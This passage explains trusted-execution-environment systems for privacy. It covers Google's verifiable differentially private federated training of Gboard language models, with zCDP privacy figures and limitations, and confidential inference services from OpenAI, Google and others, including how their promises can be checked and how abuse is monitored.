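4. The training program reads the data inside a TEE, adds DP noise and releases the model.

Anyone can read the program in the log and check that it adds the noise. Daly and colleagues describe this as the first federated system whose central DP guarantee outsiders can verify. In Google's earlier system, people could inspect the software on their own phones with some effort, but could not check what the server did.

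The system also limits where training can restart after a crash. If a training run releases a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206, it can restart only from a state saved after rounds 200 to 205. Restarting from round 195 would release the round-200 model a second time with fresh noise, and the operator could average the two versions.

Daly and colleagues tested an English language model in a live experiment with 3.5 million devices in each group. They report the privacy loss in zero-concentrated DP (zCDP), which uses a single number, ρ. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every α > 1, the Rényi divergence of order α between its outputs on neighbouring datasets is at most ρα. The values of ρ add up over repeated releases. For Gaussian noise, ρ = μ²/2, and the standard conversion to ordinary DP is

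ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

The last two rows of the table follow from these formulas.

| Measure | Earlier production model | Model trained in TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy loss (ρ) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Highest success rate of a membership attack from even odds | 71% | 63% |

The 0.641 figure is adjusted to the new model's training method, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The test found no clear difference in typing speed or in the share of suggestions that people changed. The privacy budget ρ is a third as large, but ε falls by less than half because it depends mainly on the square root of ρ.

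These figures apply to everything that one device contributes, a much larger privacy unit than VaultGemma's single text sequence. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes earlier Gboard models whose training also protected whole users. The first of these, a Spanish model announced in Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022), had a guarantee of ρ = 0.81, and the guarantee has improved since then.

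The TEE system reduces the privacy loss by collecting all the data before training starts, which lets the program schedule when to use each device's data. The sealed hardware alone doesn't reduce it. Earlier, phones computed the gradients and could take part only while they were charging, on Wi-Fi and free to finish the work. Under that arrangement, 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices contributed to a Japanese model over 38 days. The TEE system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

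Gboard trains its models with DP-FTRL, a relative of DP-SGD that adds noise correlated from one round to the next. DP-FTRL needs less noise if each device takes part rarely and at widely spaced intervals. Over 5,000 rounds of training the English model, a device could take part up to eight times in the earlier system, at least 561 rounds apart. In the TEE system, it took part at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. The noise multiplier fell from 9.54 to 5.16 for the same guarantee of ρ = 0.232.

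Google has so far used the system only for models with up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Larger models would probably need TEEs with graphics processors and faster links between machines. The operator can also see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so the guarantee can't benefit from amplification by subsampling. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding the selection, for example by having the program fetch more uploads than it needs.

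A more serious limit is the security of the hardware. An operator might learn something from side channels, such as how long a step takes or which parts of memory a program reads, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known weaknesses. The new system also makes a breach more harmful, because phones now upload the training data itself instead of gradients. An attacker who broke into the TEE might read what people had typed. The decryption keys expire after a set period, which limits how much data is exposed at any one time.

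### Sealed hardware for queries

TEEs can also protect the doctor's query. The doctor's computer encrypts the patient's record so that only a TEE running the diabetes model can read it, and the TEE encrypts the answer for the doctor. The model receives the exact age, weight and blood sugar, so it avoids the loss of accuracy caused by adding noise to queries. A TEE can also hide the model's weights from the company that runs the computers, an aim described in Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*. Homomorphic encryption would avoid decrypting the query at all, but Anthropic considers it too immature for AI models at the scale and speed they require.

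OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of business customers on November 25, 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted while specially isolated hardware processes them, and that in theory even OpenAI's engineers can't read them. OpenAI lists the service as an alpha version and has given no date for general release. Apple, Google and Meta already run similar services.

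How much a customer can check depends on what the provider publishes. *OpenPcc* (2026) finds that the promises of Google's Private AI Compute service are hard to verify because the code is closed and there is no compiled program to inspect. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, users of such services also have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse.

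Abuse is harder to monitor when nobody at the company may read the queries. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a companion system, Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for signs of misuse across a customer's related requests. The system is designed to send the full alert to the customer and only the type and severity of the problem to OpenAI's staff, so the company still learns a little about the queries.

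Neither adding noise to queries nor running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) stops the model's answers from leaking its training data. A TEE may make membership inference harder to notice, because the hospital can no longer see when someone sends thousands of slightly altered copies of one patient's record. The hospital could, however, run a check for such patterns inside the TEE.
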